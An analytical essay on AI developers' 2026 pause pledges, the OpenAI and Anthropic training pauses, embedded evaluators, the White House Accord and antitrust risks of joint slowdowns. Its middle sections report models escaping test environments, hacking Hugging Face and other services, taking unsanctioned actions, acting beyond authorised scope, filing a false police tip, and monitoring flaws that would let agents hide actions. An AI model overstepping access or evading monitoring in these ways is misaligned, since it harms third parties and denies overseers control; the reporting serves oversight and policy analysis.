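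In October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the change in a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also listed sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as withholding its Mythos models from general release between February and June. These sacrifices are evidence that Anthropic sometimes holds back, but a rival deciding whether to do the same needs to know what Anthropic will do next time.

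The old promise could also have drawn attention to danger, because governments and the public would probably notice if a leading company stopped work on its next model because it thought the model was too dangerous. Williams and Freund doubt that people would react the same way to a Risk Report that described the danger as unacceptable but included a justification for releasing the model anyway. They were less worried than some other critics about losing the promise, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

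Much of the new policy depends on Anthropic's judgement of its own work. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complains that the company promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides what counts as one. Its published safety goals have the same problem. In February 2026, for example, it set itself the goal of finding ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it compared its automated system with the outsiders' findings and met the goal in October, almost three months early. The result may be correct, but it rests on Anthropic's own comparison.

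Anthropic replies that no well-established organisations exist to review such reports. Its policy requires a full external review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewers. Williams and Freund answer that Anthropic could help create suitable organisations by committing to work with them. The chemical companies in Responsible Care also assessed their own progress, but Anthropic publishes far more about its reasoning than they did, which at least lets outsiders look for mistakes.

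### What other companies' frameworks allow

Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, without adding anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by then, many of them modeled on Anthropic's. But Anthropic's main rivals had already allowed for exceptions a year earlier.

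OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that reducing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

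The last condition prevents two companies with the same clause from driving each other's safeguards down, since neither may go below the other. But if a third company without the clause removes nearly all its safeguards, the other two could reduce theirs to just above that level, provided they could argue that this added little risk.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is looser. It presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and says that Google's adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. It doesn't specify how many others must do so, or require Google to announce when it relaxes a safeguard because of what other developers do.

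Meta's first framework, published the same month, also depended on what competitors did, but less obviously. Meta said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of several catastrophic attacks if it couldn't reduce the risk. A model that helps with an attack only as much as existing tools do wouldn't meet that description. If a rival had already released a model that made the attack possible, Meta could go ahead without invoking any exception.

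In the summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, reported that all four companies had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. The institute collects evidence from public documents and a questionnaire for the companies, and a panel of outside experts uses it to grade them. The finding is a judgement about the companies' policies, so it can't show whether any of them would have paused under the earlier wording. It also groups quite different changes together. For Anthropic, at least, the judgement is hard to dispute, because Karnofsky himself called the move away from an implied unilateral pause the biggest change in version 3.

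### Whether a company can tell that its condition holds

A conditional pledge works only if whoever makes it can find out what the others are doing. Brown and Warren could check television stations' public logs, and the United States and Russia can photograph each other's missile silos. An AI developer has to judge the safeguards on rivals' most advanced models, some of which may be unreleased or even unannounced. Anthropic had Mythos-class models for about four months before it made them generally available, and a rival could do the same without telling anyone.

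It is especially hard to establish that all competitors are careful. Suppose Anthropic has five close competitors and is 90% confident that each one has strong safeguards. If these judgements are independent, it can be only 59% confident that all five do, which falls short of the strong evidence its policy requires. Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether one of its three situations applies, and will have to use its judgement.

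Under version 2, Anthropic could relax its safeguards only if it had reason to think a rival was careless. Now it has to delay only if it has clear evidence that its rivals are far behind or strong evidence that they are careful. A company that knows little about its competitors would therefore have held back under the old rule but may go ahead under the new one.

Outside inspectors could make it easier to check whether competitors have met a pledge's condition. Amodei proposed that AI companies give embedded evaluators the same kind of access employees have, and Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators. If the same evaluators worked at every frontier developer, they could report whether each company's safeguards were adequate without revealing its secrets. Mutual restraint would also make some safeguards cheaper. Anthropic's recommendations call for security against the strongest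 attackers outside a credible safety regime, so companies inside the regime wouldn't have to defend their models against one another.

### Whether a conditional pledge moves anyone else

A rival that is willing to be careful may worry that Anthropic will undercut it. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors offers some reassurance, which is useful if the rival wants to hold back as long as others do, as in a stag hunt. But the promise applies only if every close competitor is careful. If one isn't, a careful rival gets nothing for its effort, except perhaps an attempt by Anthropic to copy those of its safeguards that are easier to adopt. The rival's incentive to hold back therefore depends on the least careful company, which it can't control.

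Conditional promises also preserve restraint better than they create it. Suppose two developers both adopt Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors. If both have strong safeguards, each has to maintain them, but if both have weak ones, neither promise applies and they can keep racing without breaking them. If both had adopted version 2 instead, they would have started with a duty to use strong safeguards, and one would have had to fall short before the other could follow.

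The promise also lacks the penalty that made conditional agreements work in Han and colleagues' model. If a rival abandons its safeguards, Anthropic can relax its own but cannot slow the rival down. That might not deter a company that expects to win the race.

The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* calls Anthropic's earlier promise to slow down if every rival did too "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival never will. This criticism is fair for the promise to match careful competitors, though the number of companies close to the frontier could fall until agreement among them is realistic. It doesn't apply to the promise to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead, since no rival has to agree. But Anthropic could lose its lead while it waits, and it may then resume.

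A company's example might influence rivals even if its formal promises don't. Amodei says that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in it. But this is the recollection of an executive with an interest in the strategy, and it concerns practices that help a company recruit, whereas a long pause could make a company lose customers and fall behind competitors. Mowshowitz adds that candidates may name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts people.

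Anthropic can hold back even when none of its three situations applies. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it had postponed early training of its next model by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Appendix A does not seem to have required the delay. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders could not check either the original date or the new one, so a rival that wanted to reciprocate would have had to trust Anthropic about both.

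## Pauses and joint promises by AI companies in 2026

Anthropic's six-week postponement was the latest of several pauses in a year when companies were weakening their promises to pause. Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise in February, and by the summer the Future of Life Institute judged that Anthropic's main rivals had weakened or dropped theirs too. Yet OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models between July and October, and Anthropic halted some of its riskier work that summer. Companies may hold back whether or not they have promised to, or these pauses may have had little in common with the ones they used to promise.

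### OpenAI's summer pause

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. It announced this on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

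The hack was one reason for slowing down, and Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, was another. On August 7 OpenAI said that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra had played no part in the July hack. OpenAI slowed the model's release and voluntarily told the Trump administration, as a White House official confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

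OpenAI restarted that run on August 28, after putting new security requirements in place. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level but judged the safeguards good enough for release. In tests that tried to trick Astra into helping with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, though OpenAI also used other filters and monitoring.

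Much of OpenAI's work continued throughout. The company stressed in *Pacing our model development* that this was not a pause on all research, training or customer products.

Anthropic did not match the pause. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, it had said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That confidence is a little surprising, because Britain's AI Security Institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) attributes only two to GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison may be unfair if the institute tested Mythos 5 more, but it gives little reason to think Anthropic had less to fix.

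### Anthropic's halt and OpenAI's second pause

Anthropic stopped some work that summer after its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests in which they accidentally had an internet connection. In an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Each company was dealing with its own incidents, and because Anthropic's disclosure came almost two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, they were probably not holding back in response to each other.

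In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found several ways out, including some that reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and ended the 11-day pause on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

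No rival appears to have stopped training in response. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that OpenAI didn't announce the restart until October 23, so a company that had promised to pause for as long as OpenAI did could have paused three weeks longer than OpenAI.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Stronger containment around a research cluster would not fix this, because the problem was the model's own behaviour.

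### Fixing a fault or giving up ground

A pause is restraint only if carrying on would have benefited OpenAI, and that isn't obvious. Suppose a two-week pause costs a developer $300 million, while continuing to train without fixing its security carries a 5% chance of an incident that costs it $10 billion in damages and lost customers. The expected loss from continuing is $500 million, so the developer should pause even if it considers only its own interests. If the chance is only 1%, the expected loss is $100 million, and a developer that pauses anyway is giving something up.

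Nobody outside OpenAI knows which case is closer to the truth, but the way its training pauses ended suggests that it was mostly fixing its own faults. It resumed training once it had strengthened its security, without waiting for any rival to act. Similarly, a car maker might stop its assembly line to fix a dangerous machine without anyone expecting its competitors to stop theirs.

The pauses still had drawbacks for the companies. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on its safety team, told the Associated Press that new generations of models now come only weeks apart, so even a two-week delay could let a close rival get ahead.

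The new monitoring may be a greater burden on OpenAI in the long run than its training pauses. OpenAI put the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of that used by the work it monitors. A company with a fixed amount of computing power for both could therefore do about a sixth less work than a rival that has the same amount and monitors nothing. This burden continues every day, not just during a pause, and customers never see most of the benefit. If OpenAI keeps monitoring when a rival doesn't, that will be better evidence of restraint than either of its training pauses.

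The model postponements are more like the pauses that safety frameworks used to promise. By delaying Astra, OpenAI risked letting competitors release a comparable model first. Anthropic's postponement in November may have set the company back more, since it lasted longer and delayed the start of a new model, though outsiders can't check the dates.

### Why the companies stopped

The timing suggests that the incidents prompted the companies' restraint. Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge five months before the Hugging Face hack, and Axios wrote that OpenAI's delay of Astra in August might be the first time a frontier developer had slowed one of its own models over hacking risks. A person familiar with the companies told Axios that the hack had led to a broader change in how the companies thought about building larger models safely.

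The companies also had legal reasons to be careful. In a letter dated September 9, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) told OpenAI that some of its agents' actions could be considered a federal crime. The letter came too late to explain the August pause, but it may have made OpenAI quicker to stop training later in September. The AI Kill Switch Act, which members of Congress introduced in July after the hack, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. Its supporters wanted to pass it by the end of the year, according to an article published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

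The White House was much less threatening. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Fear of new law is therefore a plausible reason for restraint only if companies feared action by Congress, the courts or a later president. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and few investors would want to buy shares in a company whose software might break into another company's servers.

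Employees probably mattered too, since AI companies compete for a small number of skilled people and so have a selfish reason to listen to them. Dan Shipper, who runs the software and media company Every, told Axios that researchers inside the labs were worried because the problem seemed more widespread than they first thought. OpenAI had recently lost several senior safety staff, including its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, argued that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause.

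OpenAI would listen only up to a point. In October three researchers announced that it had fired them, and wrote that fear and unclear rules were holding back its safety work. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. The researchers' criticism and OpenAI's explanation could both be true.

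A written pledge best explains the delay of Astra. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set a level of hacking ability that required stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI declared that Astra might have reached this level, without waiting to be sure, and held back parts of the work until it had the safeguards. A company that wanted to hurry could have kept testing until the evidence was clearer.

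Still, OpenAI decided both that Astra had crossed the threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient. Under California's SB 53, ignoring the threshold might have been illegal as well as embarrassing. On the day OpenAI announced the training pause, it also said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. The rewrite could make another pause more or less likely.

Anthropic's reasons for stopping work are similarly hard to determine. Mowshowitz accepts that it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, but thinks that at other times it is forced to act by circumstances that outsiders can't easily see. An incident that a company hasn't yet disclosed would be one example.

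### A letter and an essay

Nobody asked rivals to match the pauses of July and August, but some people inside the companies wanted a joint slowdown. In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement on pacing the frontier. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, which is a collective action problem, and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Despite their seniority, their signatures did not commit their employers to anything.

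On September 12, Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. One reason was that AI was now helping to build its own successors, which could make progress much faster. The other was his fear, after the Hugging Face hack, that within six to twelve months stronger agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

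His plan has three steps, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows the practices it claims to follow.
- Frontier developers in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

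Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time well. His plan didn't call for stopping training, and he combined it with tighter restrictions on exports of AI chips to keep China from using the time to overtake the United States.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the same day that he agreed about pacing the frontier and that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also said they agreed.

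It's less clear that they agreed to the same thing. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would do little about either of Amodei's worries, because the agents that hacked Hugging Face were in a test environment, and a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its research.

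The second step is the only one that would directly make companies in the United States slow down together, and it's the vaguest. A working agreement would need to specify what must slow down, such as the size of training runs or the time between them, and what happens when a company doesn't comply. None of the four executives proposed either in public that day. The United States and Russia took about a year to negotiate New START, even though they had decades of practice and were counting physical objects.

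### Evaluators inside the companies

The first step has made more progress, and part of it began before the essay. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, each placed one researcher at OpenAI. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI gave the researchers access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices, which never left the building.

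In three weeks, two people found several flaws in OpenAI's monitoring. Agents could have exploited one flaw to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood have not verified the patches.

Outsiders could not have found these flaws by reading OpenAI's published documents. The public learned about them only on October 22, more than two months after the exercise ended. OpenAI received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish a broad summary and let OpenAI redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, though they expect more openness next time.

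OpenAI also set narrow terms for the same two organisations' separate investigation of the Hugging Face hack. Senator Blumenthal's letter cites a New York Times report that OpenAI gave them data from only one week of the operation and restricted other access. The letter adds that researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts, and suggests that the operation was broader than OpenAI had admitted. Inspectors who see only what the company selects can find faults but can't rule out others.

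By early October, only two of the five companies had described anything like the access that Amodei proposed. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and Anthropic said it was bringing some in. Google said it did appropriate testing and was working with others to establish norms. Meta pointed to its updated standards for training and releasing models and to changes in how its board is run. SpaceXAI did not answer.

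Companies have a fairly good reason to hesitate to let evaluators work inside them, because an evaluator could take a company's secrets to a rival. But if each company picks its own evaluators and edits what they publish, its rivals learn little about whether it is holding back. Evaluators would have to report on the speed of development as well as safety. The researchers at OpenAI examined its monitoring, and Anthropic can't work out from a flaw in that monitoring when OpenAI will begin its next large training run.

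### The White House Accord

On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chip maker Nvidia made identically worded promises by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon came to the White House that day but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

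The Accord is 308 words long and contains four main promises. CNA reported that members of Trump's AI task force met the signatories on December 3 and set dates for the promises.

| Promise in the Accord | Date set in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking | Announce a process by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
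| An internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems | Form it by December 31, 2026 |
| An external auditor or evaluator that independently assesses the controls | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
| An independent board committee that oversees all of this | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. According to the accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

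A company faces no penalty if it misses a date or ignores its auditor. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. Each company therefore sets its own minimum standards, as the chemical companies in Responsible Care set their own targets. It also hires the firm that judges whether it meets those standards.

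Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, warned that such evaluators are vulnerable to pressure from the company. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), considers the Accord weaker than the promises companies made to the Biden White House, which came with specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports.

The dates are still an improvement, since the Seoul deadline seems to have made some companies act sooner. By February 2027, outsiders should at least be able to ask whether each company has an auditor and whether its board committee has met. An auditor might also be more useful than a framework, because its staff can ask questions. But the promise about the board is only to "aim" to meet, and the reported milestones don't require anyone to publish the auditor's findings.

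Companies may also feel more pressure from the administration than the Accord's text suggests. In October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. The White House responded that notifying the government and fixing such problems was "not optional". The FTC had also opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. Its chairman sits on the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump set up on October 4 and that is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A member of that group could therefore investigate a signatory that ignored the Accord.

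The Accord does not require companies to slow down, and it omits Amodei's proposed limits on the rate of progress. A company could keep every promise in it, monitor its models closely, have an excellent auditor and still train its next model as fast as it can. The controls would take some computing power and perhaps some time, but since all six companies signed, none should lose much ground to the others by adopting them. Any help the Accord gives to restraint comes from making an ordinary level of care less of a competitive disadvantage.

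### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Companies have a legal reason to avoid promising each other such limits. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The classic offence is a deal between competitors to raise prices or produce less, which leaves customers paying more or getting less than they would under competition. An agreement to release better models later looks similar, because subscribers would pay the same monthly fee for a worse product.

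The law treats separate decisions differently from agreements. If OpenAI delays a model because it's dangerous, and Anthropic then decides by itself to do the same, they probably haven't broken the law. If they first agree that both will wait until March, they may have, even though the public sees the same two delays.

AI companies that jointly promise restraint may violate antitrust law even if their intentions are good. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court replied, in effect, that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that an industry can't defend a restraint by arguing that competition is unsafe. AI companies could argue that their case is different if they had agreed only on safety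 standards, which leave them free to compete in other ways. That argument would be harder to make for a limit on the rate of progress.

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the essay and the other executives' public replies to it the same day amounted to an illegal deal. They also cite the July letter as a sign that the coordination had begun months earlier.

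The plaintiffs object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to a company that slows down by itself for the sake of safety. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. This objection is more serious than a complaint about subscription fees, because companies that set the pace together could also agree to a low standard of safety, with no safer competitor to put pressure on them.

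Four executives agreeing in public with a general idea seems like weak evidence of an actual deal, though. They named no dates or amounts, and Musk said at nearly the same time that research was unlikely to slow. The plaintiffs would probably have to show that the companies held back together, and the pauses of 2026 don't look coordinated, since OpenAI stopped after its own incidents and Anthropic said it didn't need to stop.

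The suit may discourage cooperation even if it fails. A company's lawyers can read a conditional pledge as an offer and a rival's matching pledge as an acceptance, and successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Promises that don't depend on rivals are the safest legally, but they are also the hardest to keep in a close race. Anthropic's clauses about matching careful competitors may be fairly safe because each applies to Anthropic alone, whatever the others agree to. A schedule signed by all the companies would be much riskier.

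Amodei had already written that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". He asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Such a waiver might let companies compare incidents and safeguards, but it probably wouldn't cover an agreement on how fast to develop AI. Even if the Justice Department promised not to sue, subscribers still could, so firm protection would probably need an act of Congress.

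Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin giving the public more confidence. That is true of embedded evaluators, which any company can invite in alone, but less convincing for the second step of Amodei's plan, which by definition requires an agreement.

The government has helped a little, since the Accord gives rivals an official reason to meet and discuss standards. But Trump shows no sign of wanting them to discuss slowing down, and he believes the United States has to win the race with China. The companies' proposal did not reassure China either. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, which called the plan a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. An American antitrust waiver would let American companies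 agree with one another without any promise from their Chinese competitors.
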